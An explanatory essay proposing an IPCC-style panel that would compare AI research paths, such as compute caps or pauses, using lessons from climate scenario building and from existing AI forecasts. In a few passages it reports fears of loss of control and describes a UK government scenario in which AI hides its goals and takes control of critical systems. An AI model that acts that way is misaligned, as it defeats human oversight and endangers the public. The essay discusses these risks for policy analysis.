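# An IPCC-style assessment of AI research paths and their risks

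## The proposal and the ideas it rests on

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) is the United Nations body that assesses published climate research for governments. Its reports compare a small set of shared emissions scenarios and describe what each would lead to, so that governments with opposed interests can debate the same possible futures. In an IPCC-style assessment of artificial intelligence, a standing panel of experts would define several paths that AI research could take, ranging from unrestricted growth in computing power to strict limits on it. For each path, the panel would estimate what AI systems could do by a given year, what benefits would follow and what could go wrong. Governments would receive the results and choose among the paths themselves.

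Each path is a scenario, an internally consistent account of how the future could go under stated assumptions. A forecast, by contrast, claims that something will happen or gives its probability. The Stockholm Environment Institute (SEI) likewise does not treat the long-term scenarios of climate research as predictions, because the uncertainty is too high. The distinction also matters for AI because governments could bring about many of the paths themselves. A minister deciding whether to limit AI training is helped much more by an estimate of the limit's effects than by the odds that it will be adopted. For example, a finding might be that if governments capped training at today's level, AI that can do a research scientist's whole job would arrive five to fifteen years later than without a cap, with low confidence in the upper figure. These numbers are invented to show the form a finding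 would take.

The proposal is separate from the IPCC's use of AI tools to prepare its reports and from AI's effect on the climate, the topic of *AI worsens climate change, integrated assessment shows* (2026).

### Compute, scaling and superintelligence

Most of the paths depend on compute, the computing power used to train or run AI models. Engineers count it in floating-point operations (FLOP), which are single arithmetic steps such as one multiplication. FLOP measure an amount of computation, as kilowatt-hours measure an amount of electricity, while a chip's speed is a rate, in operations per second. Ten thousand chips, each running at 10^15 operations per second, would perform about 8.6 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days of continuous use. Real chips spend part of their time waiting for data, so the true count would be lower.

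Scaling is the practice of training larger models with more data and more compute, in the expectation that they will become more capable. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025), which argues for a worldwide "pause button" on large training runs, cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the compute used to train top models grew 1.5 billion times in fourteen years. This is roughly four and a half times a year, or a doubling every five and a half months. The past growth is close to a measured quantity, but predicting how much capability the next few doublings will add requires judgment.

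Many proposals to limit AI development rely on a compute threshold, an amount of compute above which a rule or ban applies. They target compute because it requires chips, buildings and electricity, all of which inspectors can in principle find and count. But as algorithms improve, developers can reach the same capability with less compute, so a fixed threshold restrains them less each year unless governments lower it or also restrict research on methods.

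A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time, so a law on "frontier models" that names no threshold covers different systems every year. Superintelligence means AI that greatly exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual work. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (2016) defines it more strictly, as AI that is significantly more intelligent than humans in all respects. Two panels using these different definitions could give different dates for the arrival of superintelligence, even if they agreed on the course of events.

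Many people who fear superintelligence expect it to follow an intelligence explosion, a sharp speed-up in AI progress that begins when AI does the AI research. They most fear loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop AI systems.

### Why the two sides talk past each other

People who argue about pausing or accelerating AI often start from different predictions about the future. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Geoffrey Irving (2026), until recently chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, put the chance that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI at about 50 percent and called for a pause now. A month later, in *Good News and Bad News About AGI and Climate Change*, Hattiangadi, Dubhashi and colleagues (2026) wrote that any rational estimate of that risk "should be minuscule".

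Both numbers rest on the same ignorance about how AI will develop. Irving argues from AI's capacities and motivations and from how people may act, but says that the figure is not meant to be precise and reflects how many basic debates remain open. Hattiangadi and colleagues point out that nobody can describe the steps from automated AI research to artificial general intelligence (AGI, roughly AI that matches people across most intellectual work). Progress could stall for lack of hardware, data or some idea in cognitive science. They are right about this, but their conclusion goes too far, since a claim that is "highly uncertain", as they also call it, could still be true. Ignorance about an event does not justify a probability near zero or a probability of one half.

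The two camps might also agree on more in practice than their dispute over the size of that one number suggests. Hattiangadi and colleagues think the race to build AGI is dangerous for another reason, its energy use. They cite a projection that AI will account for 3 percent of the world's energy consumption by 2030, and expect fossil fuels to meet most of the extra demand. A path on which compute grows more slowly would presumably suit both them and Irving.

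Elsewhere the two sides worry about different harms. At a panel in November 2026, Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called for a pause in frontier training. Max Hodak, a neurotechnology entrepreneur, replied that a ban on training would mean "an exhaustive surveillance state" (Constantin 2026, *DealBook AI panel*). Neither concern lessens the other, so weighing them requires estimating, for the same research path, how much risk a ban would remove and how much monitoring it would need.

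The dispute among leaders is similar. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, argued in September 2026 that an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment, the work of making AI do what people intend. President Trump objected that a slowdown would let China catch up, and China's foreign ministry dismissed the appeal as fearmongering. TechRadar's *Why are US AI giants calling for ‘Pacing The Frontier’* sets out all three positions. Amodei's case depends on how much a year of safety work achieves, while Trump's depends on how fast a rival would close the gap, and an estimate of one would not settle the other.

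More debate may not close such gaps. Convergence Analysis, a research group that works on AI strategy, describes a tournament in which the Forecasting Research Institute gave domain experts and "superforecasters", people with strong records of prediction, an incentive to persuade one another about existential risks. After months of argument and thousands of forecasts, their estimates of the risk from AI had not converged. Convergence Analysis recommends evaluating strategies across several plausible futures instead of relying on a single predicted one. In a similar spirit, Yoshua Bengio, who co-chairs the UN's scientific panel on AI, has called for "a global rational discussion about what is going on" that considers both the uncertainty and the severity of the risks, as The Straits Times' *UN AI experts warn against ‘apocalyptic’ rhetoric on risks* (2026) reports.

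Irving's essay expects the fundamental disputes to stay open until it is too late to change course, and it warns against letting them divert urgent decisions. This is a strong objection to waiting for a panel to agree, but a weaker one to a panel that publishes its disagreements. Even that panel would be of little use if its first results took longer than the two to ten years in which Irving thinks the outcome will be decided.

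### Where the idea comes from

The proposal has no obvious founding text or clear inventor. People working on risk models, forecasting and government planning each came up with parts of it, some without the IPCC in mind.

The closest thing to a direct call for such an assessment came from a workshop of 22 experts in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modeling and governance. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that participants saw the appeal of a structure like the IPCC, in which independent groups build their own risk models and one overarching body brings the results together. Participants also knew the IPCC's weaknesses, especially political pressure, and the report lists the design of a better-protected body among its research priorities. Its scope is narrower than the proposal's, covering catastrophic misuse of AI in cyberattacks and in chemical,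 biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, along with some kinds of loss of control. It leaves out jobs and bias, and does not examine how the risks would differ between research policies.

*NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (2025) had earlier taken up another part of the IPCC, its procedure for reaching consensus among nominated experts, and proposed pilots at NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference. It concedes that AI experts disagree most about extreme risks. This is a problem for a consensus process, because those are the risks governments most want answers about. A comparison of research paths is better suited to them, since it can report the disagreement as a range.

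*AI risk and policy forecasts from Metaculus and FLI* reports an early attempt, made in 2023, to compare policies in this way. Metaculus runs a forecasting platform, and the Future of Life Institute (FLI) had just published an open letter asking for a six-month pause on leading AI development. They brought together professional forecasters and subject experts, and combined scenarios with probability forecasts to look for the policies that would most reduce existential risk from misaligned AI, meaning AI whose goals depart from what its makers intend. The exercise used shared scenarios and numbers, but it looked only for policies that reduce this one risk, so it could not show governments what they would give up by adopting those policies.

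Thomas Larsen made the plainest request for more scenarios in July 2026. He works at the AI Futures Project, a small group that writes detailed stories about the future of AI. Its best-known scenario, *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025), aimed at predictive accuracy and offered prizes for the best alternative scenarios. Its second, *AI 2040*, recommends Plan A, in which the world delays superintelligence until 2040, makes all AI research public and lets dozens of companies catch up with the leaders. The day after *AI 2040* came out, Larsen (2026) asked in *Plan A* for "a large set of competing concrete scenarios", some predictive and some prescriptive, with the prescriptive ones laying out a plan in detail.

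His reason is that most plans for AI stay abstract so as to fit many possible futures. Readers then cannot see the tradeoffs, and contradictions can hide in a plan that nobody has worked through even once. He names four rivals to Plan A that deserve the treatment:

- an indefinite halt to progress in frontier capabilities, lasting at least a few years and ending when some condition is met, such as progress in alignment
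- strict regulation at home first, with an international deal later if one proves necessary
- arms-control agreements that limit how many AI chips each country holds or acquires
- an international project to build frontier AI, which he calls a "CERN for AI" after the European physics laboratory, with every other project held well behind it

Larsen also wants variants of Plan A itself. One of his examples addresses an objection from the researcher Tom Davidson, who says Plan A leaves "dry tinder", a large stock of chips that rules keep away from the most dangerous research. If the rules collapsed, developers could quickly turn those chips to that research. A variant that held down the number of chips, and relied less on restricting algorithms, would leave fewer chips to redirect, and Larsen thinks it would be easier to enforce. The two plans could look alike for years, and the difference might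 become clear only if an agreement failed.

Larsen's proposal is still some way from an assessment. Authors who write separate stories each bring their own assumptions about how fast AI improves and how hard alignment is, so a plan can look good because its author was optimistic. His suggestion that people take Plan A and change one assumption at a time comes closer, because most of the scenario stays the same.

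### The four parts of the framework

A full assessment would need a set of research paths, a model linking each path to AI capability, a model linking capability to risk, and a way to report uncertainty.

A research path states what AI developers may do and how much compute they use over time. It has to be specific enough to use as input to a model, such as a ban on training runs above 10^26 FLOP until 2032, backed by inspections of large data centers. "Slow down" is too vague. The panel would have to pick a handful of paths and defend the choice, because the number of possible combinations grows quickly. Convergence Analysis shows that two features of the future with three settings each give nine scenarios, while one study it reviews, with 14 features and 47 settings in all, allowed more than 15 million.

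The five narratives in the UK government's *AI Scenarios 2030* leave out any intervention by the UK government so that officials can test policies against them. This shows how a policy would fare in a world it did not shape. Research paths instead include the policy in the scenario, which is the only way to learn what the world would be like with or without a limit on AI.

The model from path to capability would take compute and rules as inputs and estimate what AI can do, and when. For example, Larsen's group's best guess is that a tenfold cut in the compute available for AI research would make an intelligence explosion six times slower, with an 80 percent interval from 3.5 to 8, so an explosion that would have taken one year would take about six. Larsen says that most of the uncertainty comes from not knowing how fast software is improving today, so better data could narrow the interval.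 Other uncertainty would remain on every path. The second International AI Safety Report, as Computer Weekly's *Second ever international AI safety report published* (2026) summarizes it, considers it possible that progress to 2030 will plateau, slow, hold steady or accelerate dramatically.

Estimating risk from capability is harder. Jackson and colleagues describe the usual approach as mapping the causal steps from a hazard to a harm, then estimating how likely and how severe each route is. Nobody can check a model of AI catastrophe against past cases, as insurers check flood models against flood records, because no such catastrophe has happened. Modelers can still write down the causal links, and *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) connects compute, capability, safety knowledge and catastrophe in one small model. This part of the framework also has to count AI's benefits and the costs of enforcement.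 If it counted only AI's dangers, the strictest limits would come out best in every comparison, because not building AI avoids its dangers.

The panel would give ranges for the consequences of each path but no probability for the path itself, because which path is taken is partly a matter of choice. It would do best to run several models for each path. Jackson and colleagues describe an emerging consensus at their workshop that the field needs many risk models, and that comparing models that diverge shows which assumptions drive the results. Two models can give very different estimates of yearly damage and still rank two measures in the same order, and a reliable ranking may be enough for a government choosing among paths.

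Agreement between AI risk models deserves some suspicion, because many of them draw their inputs from expert judgment, and few people know both AI and, say, biological weapons well enough to give it. Five models based on the judgment of the same dozen people could agree and all be wrong. The panel would therefore need to publish the source of each number. Epoch AI's estimate of past growth in compute rests largely on records, while Larsen's sixfold slowdown comes from a model with guessed inputs and Irving's 50 percent is one person's judgment.

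## How climate scenarios are built and used

The IPCC reviews climate research but does none itself. In May 2026, after news outlets credited it with a new set of emissions scenarios, the IPCC replied that it does not run models or make measurements, and that the scenarios are part of the wider scientific literature. Its authors judge how strong the published evidence is, and governments approve the summaries line by line.

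The IPCC divides its review of the research among three working groups. Working Group I covers the physical science, and the IPCC (2026) scheduled the first expert review of the group's next report for August to October 2026. Working Group II covers the effects of warming on people and ecosystems, and how they can adapt. Working Group III covers mitigation, which means reducing emissions. Physicists, ecologists and economists share scenarios because their findings would be hard to combine if each discipline assumed a different future.

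### One scenario from start to finish

Several groups work on a climate scenario in turn before anyone can use it to estimate harm. One example is High, the highest of the seven scenarios that Van Vuuren, O'Neill and colleagues published in April 2026 in *The Scenario Model Intercomparison Project for CMIP7 (ScenarioMIP-CMIP7)*. They designed the set for the seventh phase of the Coupled Model Intercomparison Project (CMIP), a UN-backed program that coordinates dozens of climate modeling centers.

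The High scenario starts from a story in which nationalism revives, countries put up trade barriers and focus on their own security, and climate policy collapses. This story is "regional rivalry", the third of the five Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs). Each SSP describes a way societies could develop this century, with its own figures for population and economic growth.

An integrated assessment model, which links economy, energy, land and climate, then turns the story into emissions. Much of the result comes down to a piece of arithmetic called the Kaya identity:

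CO2 emissions = population × income per person × energy per unit of income × CO2 per unit of energy

Roger Pielke Jr. (2026), a political scientist who has criticized high-end climate scenarios for years, calculated these factors for the new set. In High, the world uses 929 exajoules of energy in 2100, up from 625 in 2025, and each gigajoule releases 54.8 kilograms of CO2. Multiplying the two gives about 51 billion tonnes a year, most of the 55 billion tonnes that *The CMIP7 emissions scenarios* (Hausfather, 2026) gives as High's total.

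The identity also shows why two scenarios differ. By 2100, High emits 977 billion tonnes more CO2 from energy than Medium, a scenario in which today's policies continue. Pielke attributes 302 billion tonnes of this to a larger population, 1,022 billion to less efficient use of energy and 879 billion to dirtier energy. Lower incomes reduce the difference by 1,226 billion. High is therefore a much poorer world than Medium, which total emissions alone would not show. AI paths would need the same kind of breakdown. Two paths could reach equal capability in 2035, one through more chips and the other through better algorithms, and a cap on chips would slow the first far more than the second.

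Emissions affect the climate through radiative forcing, the change in the Earth's energy balance, measured in watts per square meter. Each doubling of the CO2 in the air adds just under 4 watts. Gavin Schmidt (2026), director of NASA's Goddard Institute for Space Studies, estimates in *Scenarios, schmenarios…* that the High scenario reaches 8.5 watts about twenty years after RCP8.5, the top scenario of the 2010s, which gets there in 2100. Until now, CMIP gave modelers a fixed concentration of CO2 for each year. In the new round, most models will start from emissions and calculate how much CO2 the oceans and forests absorb, so the results will reflect the uncertainty about absorption.

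The next step is to estimate how much warming each scenario would cause. Full Earth system models simulate air, oceans, ice and vegetation, but they are slow and expensive to run. Hausfather instead ran each scenario through 841 versions of a simple climate model called FaIR, all of which fit past observations. The High scenario leads to 3.3°C of warming in 2100 compared with the late nineteenth century, with a 5 to 95 percent range of 2.6 to 4.4°C. The full models may give different figures.

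Impact researchers then combine the temperature with the original story to estimate crop losses, heat deaths or flooding. The story matters a great deal at this stage because worlds with similar emissions can differ in how well they adapt. Van Vuuren and colleagues found that the fifth pathway, a rich world that runs on fossil fuels, produced emissions close to those of the third, a divided world. They chose the third for High because a divided world would find it harder to adapt, which made it more useful for studying impacts.

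The modeling chain runs in one direction, so warming does not affect the economy that causes it. The economy in High grows as if 3.3°C of warming did it no harm, because the designers asked the modelers to leave climate damage out. Otherwise, impact researchers would count the damage twice, and the economic models cover only some kinds of damage. Van Vuuren and colleagues acknowledge that they can call High plausible only by assuming that warming has no impacts. An AI assessment could not leave out feedback in this way. AI already does part of the work of AI research, and that loop is what people worried about an intelligence explosion fear, so the model of each research path has to include it.

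### Why many models run the same scenarios

CMIP asks every center to use the same inputs, so that different emissions assumptions don't affect the comparison between models. If one model then projects 2.6°C of warming and another 4.4°C, the difference must come from the models. Centers also run each scenario several times, ideally at least five, from slightly different starting conditions to separate the trend from natural variations in the weather. These runs take a lot of computing time, which is the main reason the set of scenarios is small.

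On the economic side, several teams produced versions of each scenario, and the organizers picked one, the "marker", to pass on to the climate modelers. Each of the seven markers comes from a different integrated assessment model, so part of the difference between the High and Medium scenarios may come from differences between GCAM and IMAGE, the models that produced them. This is acceptable for climate modelers, who mainly need a good spread of emissions. But a government comparing a cap on AI training with no cap needs to know how much difference the cap itself makes, so every model in an AI assessment should run every path.

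### From IS92 to the Shared Socioeconomic Pathways

The IPCC used to write its own scenarios. An expert group drew up the first four in 1989 as inputs for climate models, and a second set of six, IS92, followed in 1992. IS92 was the first global set to cover the full range of greenhouse gases. According to *Scenarios* (2022), a chapter in a critical study of the IPCC edited by Kari De Pryck and Mike Hulme, experts recommended that researchers use all six, but many used only the high-emission IS92a as their baseline. Busy users are likely to pick a single scenario from any set, so scenario developers should decide in advance which one suits which purpose and state this next to the results.

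The next set appeared in the *Special Report on Emissions Scenarios* (SRES) of 2000. Fifty authors arranged four storylines along two axes, global against regional and economic against environmental. Six modeling teams turned the storylines into 40 scenarios. The IPCC published all 40 in a database, with six as markers. The axes made it easy to see what the set varied and what it left out. The largest gap was climate policy, which the IPCC had asked the scenarios to exclude, as it had for IS92. AI research paths avoid this gap by including policies.

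In 2006 the IPCC stopped producing scenarios and handed the work to the scientific community. It kept a role as what it called a catalyst, sponsoring meetings and setting out what its reports would need. It made the change because the published literature had grown enormously since 1992, when there had been few emissions scenarios to assess, and because modelers had persuaded the IPCC's chair that they could organize the work themselves. The change also suited the IPCC's purpose, since the IPCC would no longer be assessing scenarios it had written.

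The separation between building scenarios and assessing them was partly a formality. The modelers founded a consortium to coordinate the work, and two of its three founders had been SRES authors. Most leaders of integrated assessment groups have also been IPCC authors. An AI panel would face a worse version of this problem, because few people understand frontier AI and many of them work for companies that the paths would restrict. It should still separate the two jobs and publish who did which.

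Climate modelers needed concentrations soon, but the socioeconomic storylines would take years, so the modelers split the task. They first chose four Representative Concentration Pathways (RCPs) from scenarios already in the literature and named them after their forcing in 2100 (2.6, 4.5, 6.0 and 8.5 watts per square meter). The Shared Socioeconomic Pathways (SSPs) followed in 2017. Modelers could then combine the two in a grid of five storylines by seven forcing levels, usually adding a carbon price to bring a storyline down to a lower level, though some cells stayed empty.

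The scheme worked because climate modelers and economists had agreed on one quantity to pass between them. A climate modeler could use a forcing level without any view on trade policy, and an economist could aim for it without knowing how clouds behave. People who model AI rules and people who model AI capability would need a similar shared quantity. Effective compute, meaning physical compute multiplied by the gain from better algorithms, is the obvious candidate, although it is far harder to measure than forcing. The RCPs also show the danger of relying on a shared quantity, since people pass on the number without the assumptions behind it.

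### The 2026 set

The CMIP7 scenarios have plain names that describe their emissions. The warming figures in the table are Hausfather's middle estimates, with 5 to 95 percent ranges.

| Scenario | What happens | Storyline | Model | Warming in 2100 (°C) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | Governments roll back climate policy | SSP3 | GCAM | 3.3 (2.6–4.4) |
| High-to-Low | Like High until mid-century, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | SSP5 | WITCH | 2.8 (2.1–4.0) |
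| Medium | Policies stay at their 2025 level | SSP2 | IMAGE | 2.9 (2.2–3.9) |
| Medium-to-Low | Like Medium until 2040, then net-zero CO2 by 2100 | SSP2 | COFFEE | 2.3 (1.7–3.3) |
| Low | Warming likely stays below 2°C | SSP2 | MESSAGEix-GLOBIOM | 1.8 (1.3–2.7) |
| Low-to-Negative | Warming passes 1.5°C by a wide margin, then large-scale CO2 removal | SSP2 | AIM | 1.7 (1.2–2.5) |
| Very Low | Warming passes 1.5°C by as little as plausible | SSP1 | REMIND-MAgPIE | 1.6 (1.1–2.5) |

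The middle estimates of warming range from 1.6 to 3.3°C across the new scenarios. Hausfather ran the previous set through the same model and got 1.5 to 4.7°C, so the range has narrowed, almost entirely at the top. The bottom rose slightly because emissions did not fall after 2020 as the old low scenarios had assumed. Even in the Very Low scenario, warming peaks at about 1.8°C before declining.

The range for High alone, 2.6 to 4.4°C, is slightly wider than the gap between the highest and lowest middle estimates across the scenarios. *Scenarios for CMIP7*, from the modelers' consortium IAMC, also warns that warming under High could still exceed 4°C. Governments can influence which scenario comes about, but not how sensitive the climate is. A table of AI paths should likewise show uncertainty about the technology separately from the differences between policies, even if that makes some policies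 hard to tell apart.

Every scenario in the set assumes some climate policy, because enough countries now have such policies that a world without them would be an unrealistic baseline. The scenarios start from current policy and differ in whether governments strengthen, keep or weaken it. Van Vuuren and colleagues assign no probabilities to the scenarios, and they say that even the Medium scenario is not the most likely outcome and that futures outside the set's range are possible.

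Every scenario that limits warming depends on removing CO2 from the air. By 2150 the total removed reaches 655 billion tonnes in the Very Low scenario and 2,360 billion in Low-to-Negative. Critics discussed in *Scenarios* object that removal on anything like this scale does not exist, and that including it in nearly every ambitious scenario makes it look inevitable. They attribute this reliance partly to models that minimize cost and discount future costs. AI paths can also depend on unproven solutions. For example, a path in which governments pause training for three years while researchers solve alignment ends well because its author assumed the research would succeed. The panel should state such an assumption beside the result and also run a version of the path in which the research fails.

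The current round of climate scenarios took almost three years to get from its first design meeting, in June 2023, to a published paper, and the IPCC's next report is due in 2028 or 2029. The previous round was slower. Its economic modeling began around 2015 and the last climate runs finished in 2020, which left Working Group II with few impact studies to assess. Schmidt thinks that a decade between updates is far too long and that annual updates would be feasible with funding. AI scenarios would need updates at least that often, since Irving expects the outcome within two to ten years. Fast approximations of the slow models, such as FaIR, can help, but invited experts at an IPCC workshop on scenarios (IPCC 2023) warned that modelers should use them only between scenarios that the full models have run, never beyond them.

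### The dispute over RCP8.5

RCP8.5 was the highest of the four pathways chosen from the literature. It would almost triple the CO2 in the air by 2100 (King, 2026, *Scientists have scrapped the worst-case climate scenario*). The IPCC's fifth report gave a best estimate of 4.3°C of warming by the end of the century under this pathway. The scenario did not look absurd when it came out in 2011, because global emissions had grown by 30 percent in the previous decade and coal use by nearly 50 percent (McSweeney, Keating and Hausfather, 2026, *Factcheck*).

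The developers of RCP8.5 placed it at about the 90th percentile of published scenarios without climate policy. *High radiative forcing climate scenario relevance analyzed with a ten-million-member ensemble* (Sarofim, Smith and colleagues, 2024) explains that this does not mean a one in ten chance of reaching it, because the published scenarios were not designed to be equally likely. They reflect what modelers found interesting, and if more modelers had been interested in coal, the 90th percentile would have been higher. Percentiles in a collection of AI forecasts are not probabilities either, for the same reason.

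Some researchers called RCP8.5 "business as usual", as though the world would follow it without new action. Van Vuuren told McSweeney and colleagues that this was incorrect and that RCP8.5 had always been a low-probability, high-risk scenario. The IPCC had already used the name "Business as Usual" for one of its first scenarios in 1990.

Pielke traces the critics' case back to that scenario. One of its reviewers, Jesse Ausubel, objected that carbon emissions per unit of energy had been falling since 1900 without any climate policy, and that the scenario reversed this decline. He later called it a scenario of "technical regression". RCP8.5 had the same weakness. In 2017 Ritchie and Dowlatabadi argued that it needed a fivefold increase in coal use by 2100, which they thought exceptionally unlikely. Even Hausfather, who defends the use of high scenarios, warned in 2020 against treating RCP8.5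 as business as usual.

Pielke also argues that a bad assumption about coal is a serious flaw for some users of a scenario. A physicist may need only the CO2 concentration, but economists estimating costs, planners deciding how high to build a sea wall, and regulators and litigants also rely on the assumptions about population, income and technology behind that number.

Schmidt replies that a climate model responds to the gases, whatever produced them. High forcing could also come from lower emissions if warming released more carbon from soils and forests than expected. Sarofim and colleagues tested this by running 10,000 possible emissions futures through 1,001 versions of a simple climate model. The chance of exceeding the emissions of SSP5-8.5, the successor to RCP8.5, was 0.03 percent in 2100. The chance of exceeding 8.5 watts per square metre of forcing was 0.5 percent in 2100 and about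 7 percent by 2150. These figures rest on experts' judgments of future growth and emissions, and Sarofim and colleagues warn that such rare events are hard to estimate. Still, the results show that the likelihood of exceeding SSP5-8.5 depends heavily on whether one means its emissions or its forcing.

High-emissions scenarios are also useful for research. To describe a world at 4°C, scientists average many models that have reached 4°C, and Schmidt says that in practice only SSP5-8.5 got enough models to that level. Strong forcing also makes the climate's response easier to distinguish from natural variation. Pielke agrees that extreme scenarios have legitimate scientific uses, and Schmidt agrees that banks and consultants have treated scenarios as predictions. Their remaining disagreement is mostly about how much damage the misreading did and who should have stopped it.

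Critics and defenders of RCP8.5 disagree about whether it was always unlikely or became so as the world changed. Van Vuuren and colleagues now call its successor, SSP5-8.5, implausible because of cheaper renewables, climate policy and recent emissions. Chris Smith, one of the group, says the world made it implausible by lowering the path of emissions. Hausfather's estimate supports Smith only in part. Of the roughly 1.7°C difference in warming between SSP5-8.5 and the current-policy path, he attributes about 0.7°C to real progress in cutting emissions. He attributes the rest, more than half of the gap, to a baseline that was never particularly likely, as critics had argued.

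Most of this was lost in political debate. On 16 May 2026 President Trump posted that the UN's "TOP Climate Committee" had admitted its projections were wrong. The IPCC had neither made RCP8.5 nor retired it, having handed that work to others in 2006. A May 2025 executive order had been closer to the science when it objected, as van Vuuren did, to presenting the scenario as a likely outcome. In December, after failed climate talks, Trump claimed that a UN climate group had "debunked, withdrawn, and taken down" earlier science. *Trump Incorrectly Claims ‘Extreme’ Climate Science Was ‘Debunked’* (Yandell, 2026) found that this had not happened and that he was probably distorting the new scenarios again.

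The AI equivalent of RCP8.5 would be the path with no limits on compute. Companies would have reason to call it business as usual to show what a ban would give up, and safety campaigners would have reason to do the same to show what a ban would prevent. If chip supply or scaling then fell short and the panel corrected the path, opponents would present the correction as an admission of wrongdoing. A panel could blunt some of this criticism by stating, when it publishes a path, what the path is for and which observations would make the panel drop it, such as compute growth below twofold a year for three years. Participants at the IPCC's workshop took a small step in this direction by suggesting labels that state a scenario's purpose.

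An AI assessment should also explain why it considers its scenarios plausible. Pielke tested the new High scenario himself because, he says, the committee had released no formal analysis. He found its coal use, about 1.5 times today's level in 2100, extreme but plausible. He doubts its assumptions that energy efficiency will improve at half its past rate and that carbon per unit of energy will stop its long decline after 2050 and even rise. Van Vuuren and colleagues call plausibility a subjective judgment and leave likelihood to later research. It is fair to call plausibility subjective, but that makes it more important to write down the reasons.

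### Unequal futures

Critics also object to the inequality in many of the scenarios that the IPCC assesses, where poor countries still have much lower incomes and use much less energy than rich ones at the end of the century. Pachauri, Brutschin and colleagues (2026) review this literature in *Advancing representations of equity and justice in climate mitigation futures*. They belong to the modeling community being criticized, and most of them work at well-funded institutions in the Global North.

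They attribute this partly to who builds the models and partly to the method. The modeling groups are mainly in Europe, North America and Japan, and include few social scientists. Most models calculate the cheapest way to reach a climate target. By default, they cut emissions wherever cutting is cheap, regardless of who caused the problem or who can afford to act. The results also depend on the discount rate, which sets how much future costs count today. At 5 percent a year, a loss of $100 in fifty years counts as about $9 now, and at 1 percent it counts as about $61. A higher rate makes it look cheaper to delay cuts and rely on removing CO2 later, which leaves more of the burden to people not yet born.

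The designers of the CMIP7 scenario set reply that it is meant for climate models, which do not respond reliably to how emissions are divided around the world. They urge other researchers to combine the same warming with fairer social futures. They also made carbon prices higher in rich countries at first, with prices converging by 2050 in the Very Low scenario and by 2070 in the Low scenario. This is a reasonable defense of a tool for physicists, but people seldom use it only for that purpose. *Scenarios* adds that modelers hardly consider futures without economic growth, so governments rarely see one.

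The distribution of benefits and risks is close to the center of the argument about AI. A global cap on training runs could lock in the lead of the countries and companies that already have frontier models, but unrestricted growth could also widen it. A panel that reported only world totals for benefit and risk would hide these differences and so take a side without realizing it. Each path needs separate figures for countries that make advanced chips, countries that buy them and countries that have hardly any, and people from all three groups should help write the paths before the modeling starts.

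## Scenarios, forecasts and plans in existing work on AI

AI has no shared set of scenarios like the one climate modelers run, but many groups have written their own, and a panel would start from those. People use the word "scenario" for three things. An exploration describes what could happen, a forecast describes what probably will, and a plan describes what should happen and how to bring it about. *Scenario types and techniques* (2006), a guide to futures studies, makes the same distinction by what users need to know: what will happen, what can happen, or how to reach a target they have already chosen.

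Each type is open to different criticisms. Events can prove a forecast wrong. Explorations aren't predictions, so a critic has to show that one describes an impossible future or that the set leaves out an important one. A plan can be good even if nobody adopts it, but critics can fairly object that it would not work, would cost too much or needs consent that nobody will give.

A research path combines a policy chosen for exploration with a forecast of what would follow if governments adopted it. The forecast can be checked against events only if governments adopt that policy.

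### How readers confuse them

The best-documented confusion concerns *AI 2027*, a forecast that many readers took as a confident prediction of when AGI would arrive. In early 2026 The Guardian, The Independent and other papers reported that its writers had pushed back their forecast for dangerous AI. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists errors in this coverage, the most common of which was confusing the mode of the forecast with its median. When the scenario came out in April 2025, its authors thought 2027 was the most likely single year for AGI, which made it the mode of their forecast. The median, the date by which AGI is as likely as not to have arrived, was 2028 for Daniel Kokotajlo and 2031 for his co-author Eli Lifland.

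The most likely year for AGI to arrive can be years earlier than the median year. Suppose a hypothetical forecaster gives AGI a 10 percent chance of arriving in 2026, 20 percent in 2027, 15 percent in 2028 and 12 percent in 2029, and spreads the rest thinly over later years. The most likely year is 2027, but the chance of AGI by the end of that year is only 30 percent, and it passes 50 percent only in 2029.

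By January 2026, Kokotajlo had moved his median from 2028 to December 2030, a delay of about two and a half years. Papers that measured from his old mode instead of his old median counted an extra year of delay. He soon shortened his timeline again. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved his median more than a year earlier for AI that a company would rather keep than all its human software engineers.

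Detail also misleads readers, who often find a detailed story more convincing even though every added detail makes it less probable. A story with ten independent details, each 80 percent likely, has about an 11 percent chance of coming true. In the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland explained that he and his co-authors chose what they thought most likely on the main points, such as timing, misalignment and government involvement. They then filled in details that they knew to be individually unlikely, including the specific goals that the AI develops.

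### Explorations of what could happen

Officials across the British government use an exploration, *AI Scenarios 2030*, to test their policies. The UK's Government Office for Science built the original scenarios in 2023 with more than 70 experts. They chose five important and highly uncertain factors and gave each two extreme outcomes for 2030, which makes 32 combinations. They discarded the incoherent ones, which left 13, and the experts voted for the five they found most diverse and informative.

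The June 2026 update scores six factors from 1 to 5: capability, access to models, security, adoption, job losses and global cooperation. AI progress slows in two of the five new scenarios and continues on current trends in two more. In the fifth, Take-Off, AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks from 2029, hides its goals and gains significant control over critical systems.

The two slow scenarios, Slow Burn and Open Frontier, both score 1 for capability, but security scores 4 in Slow Burn and 2 in Open Frontier, where models that anyone can download have narrowed the gap with the best private ones and help attackers more than defenders. An estimate of risk based on capability alone would be the same for both scenarios. The set has no comparable pair of fast scenarios. Take-Off combines rapid progress with an arms race between the United States and China, so officials can't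 tell from it how much of the danger comes from speed and how much from rivalry.

*Capability-Based Planning for AI Crisis Preparedness* (2026) makes a different criticism, that the British scenarios explore possible worlds but do not identify the capabilities a government would need in them. American emergency planners once derived a list of required capabilities from 15 national planning scenarios. The criticism is fair, but it is no reason to change the British scenarios, since such a list would be a separate product based on them.

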